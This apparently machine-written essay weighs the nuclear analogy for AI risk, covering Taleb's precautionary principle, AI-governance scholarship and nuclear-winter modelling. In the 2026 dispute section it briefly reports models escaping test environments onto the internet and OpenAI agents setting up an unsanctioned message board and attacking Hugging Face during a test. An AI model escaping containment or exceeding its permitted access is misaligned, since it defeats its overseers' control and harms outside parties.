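# Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter as a comparison for advanced AI

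## What does the local-versus-systemic test ask?

People often compare advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems that exist or that developers expect to build, to nuclear weapons. Governments regulate most technologies by weighing the benefits against the expected damage and tolerating some of that damage. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons generally think this approach is not good enough for AI.

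The precautionary principle, which has many versions, is a rule for cases where the usual weighing of costs and benefits is not good enough. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by the probability writer and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three colleagues, proposed a much stricter version that covers far fewer cases. It bars any activity with a suspected risk of severe worldwide harm unless there is scientific near-certainty that the activity is safe, and those who want to go ahead must supply the evidence. From here on, "precautionary principle" means this version.

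The five authors tried the rule on nuclear energy and genetically modified crops, and concluded that it permits small-scale nuclear energy. If advanced AI resembles a reactor, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may be enough for it. The result could be different for nuclear weapons because of nuclear winter, escalation and proliferation. Nuclear winter is worldwide cooling and darkening caused by soot from burning cities that reaches the stratosphere. Escalation is the growth of a conflict to more weapons, targets or states, and proliferation is the spread of a dangerous technology to more holders.

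### Reactors, bombs and current arsenals

Nuclear reactors and bombs use the same chain reaction. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, usually uranium-235 or plutonium-239, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Reactor operators keep the reaction steady, so that each fission causes on average one more, and use the heat to make electricity. Ordinary power-reactor fuel contains only about 3 to 5% uranium-235 and cannot explode as a nuclear bomb does. In a bad accident, the fuel overheats and melts, and steam, hydrogen explosions or fire carry radioactive material out of the building.

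Bomb designers want the chain reaction to run away. They force together plutonium, or uranium enriched to around 90%, so quickly that the fissions multiply within about a millionth of a second, before the device blows itself apart. In a thermonuclear weapon, that first explosion also ignites fusion, which allows much larger yields. The nuclear power and weapons industries overlap, since a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, and reactors produce plutonium as they run.

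Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, put their total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Around 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, some 130 more than a year earlier, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. Russia and the United States had almost 86% of the total. China, which is expanding its arsenal, had roughly 620 warheads. All these figures are estimates, and outsiders now have less data to check them against because the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia declared their strategic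 deployments, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

### Ruin, and how small risks add up

The central idea in the 2014 paper is ruin, a term from gambling and insurance mathematics for a loss from which a system can never recover. A gambler who loses all his money, unlike one who loses half, cannot keep playing to win it back. Mathematicians call such a point an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it stops there, however well it would have gone afterwards. For a species the barrier is extinction. Taleb and colleagues are interested only in collective ruin, mainly the extinction of humanity or of all life on the planet, and leave individual risks, such as a farmer betting his farm, to the individual.

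A small chance of ruin becomes a large one with repetition. Suppose that each exposure brings ruin with probability p. The chance of getting through one exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent exposures is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of ruin within n exposures = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The paper's example of an individually small risk is one in ten thousand. If each exposure carries that risk of ruin, the total chance of ruin is about 1% after 100 exposures, 9.5% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. It passes 50% at exposure 6,932 and 99% at around 46,000. Ten thousand exposures take 27 years if the risk comes up daily and 10,000 years if it comes up annually.

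The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the exposures are independent. If p instead halved after every exposure, starting from one in ten thousand, the chance of ruin would never exceed two in ten thousand, even over an infinite future. So a risk that persists eventually makes ruin certain, but not every repeated risk does. Taleb and colleagues reply, in effect, that whatever reasoning made one gamble look acceptable will make the next one look acceptable too, so policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. That is a claim about how institutions behave, and it seems weaker than the theorem, because a society could take a risk once and stop, or could learn to make it smaller.

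A clean record is also poor evidence of safety here. If each exposure has a one in ten thousand chance of causing harm, somebody who goes through 1,000 exposures has a 90% chance of coming out unharmed. Feeling reassured by this has been called the Russian roulette fallacy and compared to abolishing the army because there was no war the other day. Similarly, if the chance of a nuclear attack had been one in a hundred every year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without another one.

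### Why the authors treat ruin as infinitely costly

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals. Taleb and colleagues argue that this method fails when one of the losses is ruin. They measure harm by adding up destruction over time. If d(t) is the level of destruction at time t, total harm is the integral of d(t) from now into the indefinite future. After a flood, d(t) falls back towards zero as people rebuild, so the integral is finite. After extinction, d(t) never falls, so the integral is infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, while the benefits are finite.

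They also argue that losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, because a civilisation that has lost a tenth still has a future. They conclude that the harm grows without limit as destruction approaches 100%.

Even if the best estimate of the probability is zero, some uncertainty around it still makes the expected loss infinite. Distrust of a scientific model is therefore a reason for more caution, though sceptics about climate models tend to use it to argue for less. In *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss, Taleb gave the everyday example of passengers who do not board a plane because the airline says it thinks the pilot is good but is unsure about his skills.

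Treating ruin as infinitely bad is disputable, since it makes a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance. But someone who rejects that assumption can still use the paper's test to decide which activities threaten ruin at all.

### Tails, spread and the four quadrants

That method starts from how the sizes of harmful events are distributed. In a thin-tailed distribution, no single event matters much to the total. Body weight is thin-tailed, since no one weighs as much as ten average adults. In a fat-tailed distribution, the largest event can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth is distributed this way, and one person can own more than the poorest two billion. Heart attacks are thin-tailed, so no single day will ever account for 99% of a year's cases.

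An appendix to the 2014 paper defines the boundary formally, using several independent losses from the same distribution. Under this definition, the distribution is fat-tailed if, as a threshold x rises very high, the probability that the sum of the losses exceeds x becomes the same as the probability that the largest loss alone exceeds x. This means that when the total is enormous, a single event caused it. Taleb gave Ferriss a quick way to check: if you came back from Mars to hear that a billion people had died, would you guess that the cause was Ebola or car accidents? Ebola is the better guess, even though a car accident is the more likely cause of a single death on a given day.

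Fat tails arise largely because harms are connected. If harms are independent, they average out, and by the central limit theorem the total rarely strays far from its average. If harm in one place causes harm in others, which is what propagation means here, the harms can reinforce one another and the total can grow uncontrollably. The paper's example is the 2008 financial crash. Banks had become so dependent on one another that a shock that might once have stayed in one part of the system spread around the world. The two decades of calm data before the crash had misled anyone who relied on them.

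Local harm stays bounded in place and scale, however severe it is there, while systemic harm spreads through connections until it affects the whole system. Taleb told Ferriss that someone who dies of COVID-19 raises the neighbour's odds of dying of it, but someone who drowns in a swimming pool does not raise the neighbour's odds of drowning. Natural barriers such as oceans, deserts and mountain ranges limit how far harm spreads, which is why even very large forest fires stay small by global standards. Taleb and colleagues discuss mass extinctions as exceptions, and one scenario they cite for these is that gas, ash and dust from meteor impacts and volcanoes spread through the atmosphere. A nuclear winter would require soot from burning cities to spread in a similar way.

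Combining the two distinctions gives four quadrants, and the precautionary principle governs only one of them.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

An activity in the bottom right-hand cell falls under the precautionary principle rather than cost-benefit analysis, a result that can be called the ruin verdict. This verdict applies whether the probability of disaster is large, small or unknown, and nobody has to describe the disaster in advance. On this view, scientists can establish that a risk is systemic by studying how the system is connected, without working out exactly what would go wrong.

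This last claim is the principle's main support, but it also seems the easiest part to abuse, since almost everything in a modern economy is connected. The paper's defence is that most connected things still fail locally. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic does not cause other pedestrians to do so. Scratching one's nose could in theory set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth, but life has survived trillions of small disturbances over three billion years, and that record is long enough to count as evidence. New technologies have no such record, so the burden of proof falls on their promoters.

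The principle also limits which actions it can justify. The authors want people to stop the dangerous activity or change it so that it can no longer lead to ruin, and they favour barriers that stop shocks from spreading. They distrust new interventions meant to prevent a threat, because these can create new systemic risks.

### The verdicts on nuclear energy and on crops

Taleb and colleagues' verdict on nuclear energy depends on how much of it is used. They accept that meltdowns, radiation releases and waste can do great damage. But they argue that researchers have studied these dangers extensively, that the statistical structure of the risk is known, and that the damage from local use is far smaller than global. Cost-benefit analysis is therefore meaningful, and invoking the precautionary principle "is not appropriate for small amounts of nuclear energy". For large amounts, they say people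 should worry about an unseen risk and invoke the principle. They give no threshold between small and large, and leave it to direct analysis to find a level at which the threats stay local. They also describe waste, some of which remains toxic for hundreds of thousands of years, as an especially hard version of a problem that many industries have.

Quantity matters here because harm is non-linear and grows faster than the dose. A fall from ten metres injures a person far more than ten falls from one metre. Anything fragile that has lasted must respond to harm this way, or the accumulated small knocks would already have destroyed it. Pollution can likewise be harmless in a small dose and ruinous in a large one. The authors think nuclear exposure behaves this way, so keeping it small can keep it local.

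They think genetically modified crops clearly fall under the principle, because the plants can cross with wild relatives and spread uncontrollably, and because most people eat them in some form. Even small plantings present a systemic risk.

The authors have since diverged on reactors. Taleb told Ferriss that nuclear energy is thin-tailed if operators can diversify and insure it, with a thousand reactors in place of one. He said Chernobyl was too big, and that ten small reactors are unlikely to blow up at the same time. He added that one of his co-authors disagrees, and the journalist Scott Patterson, who was also in the conversation, identified the co-author as Read. In *Risky Business*, a short restatement of the argument, Read and Burnham list "certainly GMOs and possibly nuclear power" among the things the principle could ban. Taleb's own emphasis has also shifted, from the total quantity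 of nuclear energy in 2014 to the size of the largest single unit by 2023. Because a thousand reactors is a large quantity, the two positions are consistent only if the reactors fail independently and their combined waste and routine releases stay harmless.

### Nuclear weapons and AI in the authors' work

The 2014 paper does not classify nuclear weapons or mention AI. Its section on nuclear energy covers radiation, meltdowns and waste from power generation. The closest the paper comes to classifying weapons is a passage that describes events in the 2014 headlines, including Russia's involvement in Ukraine and "ongoing posturing in North Korea", as local decisions with possible global repercussions.

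The paper's stated aim, to protect society from the unexpected side effects of decisions, may explain part of the silence. The blast of a nuclear weapon is an effect its owner intends. Nuclear winter is a side effect in the paper's sense, and so is a war that grows beyond anyone's plan.

A search of Taleb's later statements found remarks on war but no verdict on nuclear weapons. In a 2020 interview excerpted in Acquisition Talk's *Nassim Taleb says prepare for the worst-case in fat-tailed events* (2020), he placed wars close to pandemics, which he called "the fattest of fat tails of all". The blogger adds that war can end in complete ruin, a claim that does not appear in Taleb's quoted remarks. Three years later Taleb again ranked pandemics first for fatness of tails and wars a close second, and he agreed when Ferriss asked whether such a ranking could set priorities for the precautionary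 principle. These remarks put war in the bottom row of the table, but they don't settle whether nuclear war is local or systemic, and the ruin verdict depends on that.

The search found even less on AI, and nothing that applies the 2014 test to it. Taleb's comments from 2023 are about money. He described an investment in a start-up built on language models as a trap, and in Business Insider's *'Black Swan' author Nassim Taleb warned about the stock market's brewing AI* (2023) he warned of a bubble in AI shares. NECSI, the New England Complex Systems Institute, where two of the five authors (Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam) held positions, lists two follow-ups to the paper, a statement on climate models and a reply to a reviewer. Read comes closest to the subject in *What is to be done?*. He doubts that anyone will build a genuine superintelligence and says that present systems have less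 purpose of their own than an amoeba, but he expects AI to accelerate other dangers, including accidental nuclear war. The search did not cover 2025 or 2026, so Taleb may have said more since.

### Four criteria

Applying the test to weapons and AI requires going beyond the paper, which gives no checklist. But its reasoning about reactors and crops depends on four properties, which can be put as questions about any technology.

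- Worldwide reach: could the harm extend to humanity or the biosphere as a whole, or does it have an upper bound well below that?
- Irreversibility: could the affected system recover, given time, or would the loss be permanent?
- Propagation: does harm in one place cause harm in others, and do any barriers stop it?
- Growth of harm with quantity: is there an amount of the technology small enough for its harm to stay local, and how fast does the harm grow beyond that amount?

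Fat tails are missing from the list because, according to the paper, propagation produces them. Harm counts as ruin only if it is both worldwide and irreversible. A pandemic can reach every country and humanity can still recover, while the loss of an island's only bird species is permanent but not worldwide. Unlike the other criteria, growth with quantity determines whether a limited version of the technology can escape the verdict. Small-scale nuclear energy can, but genetically modified crops cannot, because plants multiply by themselves and a small planting may not stay small.

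## Which nuclear comparisons do writers on AI risk make?

The best-known comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is a one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award in computing, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

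Because the statement is about priorities, somebody could sign it without believing that AI would do harm in the way a nuclear war does, or even that a nuclear war could cause extinction. The press release had a stronger headline, which put the risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that they wanted to open up discussion.

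Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described mechanisms separately from the 2023 statement. Bova reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks listed "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI" in an email, including the use of AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. That example is closer to the pandemics in the statement than to the nuclear war. A pathogen spreads from person to person without anyone deciding that it should, whereas a nuclear war grows because people order more strikes. The statement does not make clear which of the two AI is supposed to resemble.

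### How scholars use nuclear history

The fullest survey of these comparisons is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, which reviews 43 works. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, and added others from their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or proposed only that existing treaties or law cover particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

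Because every work in the sample uses the nuclear comparison, the review can't show how common it is next to comparisons with aviation, electricity or the internet. Hatz also doesn't count how many of the 43 works use weapons as the comparison and how many use reactors. The search terms she gives as examples include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but nothing specific to reactor safety, so she may have missed some reactor comparisons.

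She sorts the works into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it
- international security risks and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Her central finding is that authors often use the comparison for purposes that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be much alike. Some borrow vocabulary, as Hendrycks and his co-authors did when they adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into a proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage. Others look for warnings in nuclear history. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals would likewise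 find an AI agreement unfair if it froze one country's lead. Other authors revive old proposals to show that governments once took very ambitious ideas seriously.

This is a good answer to critics who only list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Those differences can make the comparison informative, for example if they mean that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. But because the comparison can be useful without close similarity, it can't establish that AI could cause ruin just because nuclear weapons could. A writer who applies the concept of deterrence to AI, for instance, has not shown that AI is that dangerous.

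### Harm, rivalry and the race to build

The comparisons closest to the precautionary principle are about the size of the harm. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that AI resembles nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics". He describes the risks from both as irreversible and global, which is almost the definition of ruin. His examples for AI are runaway automation, autonomous agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and generative models used for biological or cyber attacks. He calls these "one-way doors" but doesn't explain why people could not recover from each of them. For instance, a cyberattack could do enormous damage but leave systems that engineers can repair.

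Makrehchi also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and earlier waves of computing, and he expects familiar institutions to handle most of its effects. He uses the nuclear comparison to describe the unlikely, extreme outcomes. He sees the same pattern in nuclear weapons, which introduced a risk to civilisation while ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties.

Other writers focus more on the rivals than on the technology. Kluth's September 2026 column for Bloomberg Opinion, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, reviews the images that Cold War thinkers used for the superpowers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Writers often paired this image with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game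 in which both players would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Kluth thinks AI companies and the American and Chinese governments are in a similar position, because everyone would be safer if they all slowed down but each has to assume that the others might cheat.

He finds this picture too hopeful, because players who repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma can settle into cooperation, and he sees nothing stable in AI. He prefers the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, since the fire would kill both, but either can raise the risk of an accident. This is closer to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. If neither swerves, both get the worst possible result, so a driver who was sure the other would keep going would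 want to swerve. The danger comes from each driver waiting for the other to swerve first.

Kluth's games explain why sensible people might take a risk they would all prefer to avoid, but not what the risk is. Chicken includes a crash by definition, and Kluth's claim that in the case of AI the crash "could mean extinction" is an assumption that doesn't come from the game. He also points out that the Cold War games don't fully fit AI, because in all of them the players are humans and the technology is an object they use, while AI models may become players themselves.

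Specialists are more reluctant to speak of an arms race. According to Hatz, they tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy. In 2022, Stafford and colleagues instead built a model that combines the trade-off nuclear rivals face between gaining power and risking catastrophe with features of a patent race. In their model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the overall risk because developers respond by deploying less mature systems sooner.

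AI development is also often compared to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A few months earlier, a congressional commission on China had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire advanced AI. Both comparisons are about effort and urgency and were made by people who want the United States to win, and neither depends on AI being dangerous.

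People who worry about AI use the same history for the opposite purpose. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the bomb and tried to get colleagues to keep fission research secret. Katja Grace, in a study that Hatz reviews, found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord drew a more specific lesson from the Manhattan Project's failure to keep out Soviet spies. He argues that AI developers should not delay safety research until they are close to building powerful systems and rely on secrecy to give them time, because key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says officials and experts often compare the brief American nuclear monopoly to the position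 of whoever first builds a system that surpasses humans in every field.

### Inspectors and reactors

Altman often cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when people ask him how the world could regulate AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed an equivalent agency for AI. Hassabis has also held up the IAEA as an example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful AI chips.

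It's hard to say whether comparisons with nuclear inspections are comparisons with bombs or with reactors. IAEA inspectors spend much of their time at civilian facilities, including power reactors and enrichment plants, to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Inspections under arms control treaties concern the weapons more directly. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a warning for AI from the test-ban talks of early 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow each year, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

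Reactors appear most clearly in proposals for domestic regulation. Altman has also suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the operation of American nuclear plants, as Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note in an article that is otherwise about weapons. Hatz devotes one of her four problem areas to work of this kind, and calls it a relatively new category. Its authors usually study reactors together with aviation, medicines or finance, and they borrow fairly specific practices:

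- Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) recommend "affirmative safety", under which developers must show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance.
- Judge and colleagues (2025) want a single oversight body with deep technical expertise that monitors AI systems through development, testing and deployment.
- Ortega (2025) uses incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation as a model, and advises AI developers to decide beforehand which events they must report.
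- Trout (2024) looks at nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator liable for an accident, limits the amount, and requires insurance or a government indemnity.

The claim that writers on AI risk compare AI with bombs and ignore reactors is therefore only partly true. They use the bomb to convey how bad things could get, presumably because a reactor accident is a poor illustration of extinction. Some of them turn to reactors when they ask how a company should run a dangerous process from day to day, a problem with which reactor operators and regulators have decades of experience.

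The reactor comparison also implies a demanding standard, because affirmative safety puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the precautionary principle does. Regulators accept a small remaining risk, though, where Taleb and colleagues would require near-certainty. The liability rules are less reassuring. Taleb called nuclear energy thin-tailed on the condition that operators could diversify and insure it, but a government-backed legal cap on liability suggests that private insurers were not willing to carry the largest losses alone.

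Reactors and bombs are different objects, but Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no such division. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and the United States builds its civilian nuclear agreements around that line. Klyman and Piliero overstate how sharp the line is, since France, for example, separates plutonium for civilian reactor fuel. But they are right that AI has nothing similar. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and no "mode" separates the two uses. On this view, asking whether AI is more like a reactor or a bomb assumes a separation between peaceful and harmful uses that AI lacks.

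### The dispute in autumn 2026

By late September 2026, the comparison had become common enough to attract several critics within a few weeks. Two of them wrote an article in Foreign Affairs. Minval Politika published a Russian translation, and Digi24 summarised the article in Romanian in *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. The two critics begin by listing people who have used the analogy, including the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, and Elon Musk, who called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. They accept that both technologies are powerful, hard to control and useful for good and ill, but they object to treating nuclear governance as a template for AI.

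Part of their objection is that the nuclear record is worse than its admirers suppose. Governments that gave up nuclear weapons often did so because of American pressure or the cost, and the world avoided nuclear war partly by luck. They also argue that AI is harder to govern because private companies build it and move faster than governments can regulate them, it reaches nearly every part of the economy, and its components are harder to track than nuclear material. Finally, they argue that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all recently reported that their models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. But the authors doubt that such incidents can sustain public pressure, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage.

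The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons is a more sympathetic critic. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for the online magazine War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) compares the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, to the head of an AI company, who can likewise release a model that might eventually harm millions. She thinks the analogy is a useful warning about concentrated power, but that it makes the AI case look better than it is, because voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer to their investors.

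Gibbons then compares safety practices. The US Defense Department uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, so that nobody steals one or launches it by accident. But AI companies make money by spreading their products as widely as possible. She argues that if their models are as dangerous as some experts say, the companies should guard them as carefully as governments guard warheads, though she isn't sure they could. Her example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents in a closed environment. The agents set up an unsanctioned message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, found a way onto the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task.

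This example doesn't fit well with another of her arguments. Gibbons says that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, does its harm when people misuse a model that a company has released. But at Hugging Face the agents caused the harm during a test, without any outsider misusing a released model, and the damage she describes was local. A reactor accident seems at least as good a comparison for this failure of containment as a stolen warhead.

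International relations scholar Christopher David LaRoche discussed the subject with nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda in a podcast episode on 9 October. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) consider what eight decades of nuclear governance can teach about AI, a very different technology. They argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

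Hatz probably still offers the best defence of the comparison, and she had answered much of this criticism a year earlier. Most of the critics show that governments cannot copy nuclear institutions, but few of the scholars she reviewed wanted to copy them. The critics also draw their own lessons about luck and pressure from studying nuclear history closely, as she recommends. Chakravorti (2026) argues more boldly in Foreign Policy that AI belongs with nuclear weapons rather than with electrification or the Industrial Revolution, because it has "analogous systemic risks", a similar need for coordination, and early years marked by brinkmanship and inadequate institutions.

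Only the first of Chakravorti's reasons is about the kind of harm AI could do, and the rest of the dispute hardly addresses it. AI could still cause a catastrophe even if the critics are right that an IAEA for AI would fail. If anything, their argument makes AI seem more dangerous, since a technology that companies develop quickly and nobody can track would be a greater threat than one that a few governments guard.

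### Why size is not a mechanism

*Today's AI Threat*, a page from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, opens with a 2024 article that objects to the 2023 statement for likening AI to the sudden, all-or-nothing destruction of a nuclear attack. The article argues that nuclear winter is the better comparison because AI disrupts global systems through slow and uncertain cascades. Its examples are disinformation that sows distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken democratic debate.

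This is an improvement, because it describes how harm in one place could cause harm in others. But the mechanism in the examples doesn't support so large a comparison. Distrust and polarisation can spread through many countries, but societies have recovered from both. They would lead to ruin only if something else made the damage permanent, and the comparison to nuclear winter doesn't explain what would.

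Any argument that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war because the worst outcomes are equally bad has the same gap, since it doesn't explain how AI would cause the harm. Two disasters can have the same death toll and nothing else in common. Hendrycks's bioweapon example includes a mechanism, because an infected person can infect others, so people can argue about how contagious the pathogen would be and whether quarantine would stop it. The claim that AI is "as dangerous as nuclear weapons" includes no mechanism to argue about. An argument that nuclear war could threaten all of humanity needs a mechanism too, because even the largest warhead destroys a limited area and something would have to carry the harm beyond the places that were hit.

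## Can a nuclear war harm the whole world through its climate?

The heat, blast and most of the radioactive fallout from a nuclear weapon do their worst damage near the explosion, but smoke from burning cities could travel much further. *Public health and nuclear winter* (Vilhelmsson and Baum, 2023) suggests that nuclear winter may be the most severe harm from a nuclear war, because it threatens regions that took no part in the fighting.

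### From a burning city to a failed harvest

A nuclear explosion starts fires in two ways. Its flash of heat can ignite materials several kilometres away, unless hills, buildings or haze block it. The blast wave arrives a little later and starts more fires by wrecking buildings and breaking gas lines. It can also blow out flames and bury fuel under rubble, some of which smoulders and may flare up again. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an expert review that the US Congress ordered, says that scientists do not have a good understanding of how blast and fire interact.

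Many fires burning close together can merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air rises fast and pulls in wind from every side. Hiroshima had a firestorm, as did Hamburg and Dresden after conventional bombing. Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven terrain. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) lists the usual conditions for a firestorm, based on the mass fires of the Second World War: a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, half the buildings there alight at once, at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre of ground, and a wind slower than 3.6 metres per second.

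Fuel that burns without enough oxygen gives off soot, also called black carbon. Soot absorbs sunlight, so it keeps heating the air around it after the fire is out, and the warm air carries it higher. Modellers call this self-lofting.

How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, air mixes quickly and rain washes particles out within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, the next layer up, the air gets warmer with height. Cold air tends to stay beneath warm air, so there is little vertical mixing, and no rain falls. Soot comes down only with the stratosphere's slow circulation, which takes about three years to turn over. Meanwhile, winds spread it around the globe, over the oceans, deserts and mountain ranges that Taleb and colleagues describe as natural barriers.

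The stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan, but at only about 11 kilometres at the latitude of Hamburg, so smoke from a South Asian city has to rise further to reach it.

Once the soot has spread, less sunlight reaches the ground. Land cools quickly, while the oceans cool more slowly but can stay cold for decades, even after the soot has gone. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. The hot soot layer also speeds up chemical reactions that destroy ozone. In the cold, crops ripen late or die of frost. How many people starve depends partly on decisions such as whether governments ban food exports and whether farmers stop feeding grain to animals.

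Scientists have observed several of these steps separately. The 1815 eruption of Tambora cooled the climate with sulphur particles, after which crops failed in New England and farmers had to sell livestock they could not feed. Smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfires reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further. But large recent wildfires in Canada and Australia produced only about 0.006 to 0.02 teragrams (Tg, or million tonnes) of soot. The smallest war that most modellers study would produce 5 Tg, at least 250 times as much. The wildfires are good evidence that sunlight can lift smoke in this way, but we can't tell from them how much soot a burning city would send up.

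### The models from 1983 to 2019

The first major paper on nuclear winter appeared in *Science* in December 1983, 38 years after Hiroshima. It is known as TTAPS, after the initials of Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, who wrote it. They used a one-dimensional climate model, which represents the atmosphere as a single column of air and leaves out winds and geography. For wars of several thousand megatons, they calculated that average daylight could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. They also calculated that even 100 megatons dropped on major cities could bring months of freezing weather.

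TTAPS modelled the atmosphere as a single column of air, which cannot carry warmth from the oceans to the land, so it probably exaggerated the cold. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), large studies later in the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions but supported the general conclusion that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic cooling. One critic, the physicist Edward Teller of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that there were too many uncertainties to know what would happen, though he did not directly deny that the climate could cool.

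Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War. In 2007, Alan Robock, Brian Toon and others returned to it with modern climate models and a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, on the other's cities. The 100 bombs total 1.5 megatons, which was less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals at the time. The researchers estimated that the fires would put 5 million tonnes (5 Tg) of soot into the upper atmosphere, enough to lower temperatures and reduce rainfall for years. The cooling was milder than in the studies of superpower war, but it lasted longer because the older models had not properly represented how far smoke rises in the stratosphere.

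*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) studied the same war with a model that included the ocean, sea ice and atmospheric chemistry. The paper found that the soot would fall to 37% of its original amount in 8.7 years, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. At that rate, a tenth would remain after 20 years. Average surface temperatures would be the coldest in a thousand years, and populated areas would lose 20 to 50% of their ozone. For several years, frosts would shorten the growing season by up to 40 days.

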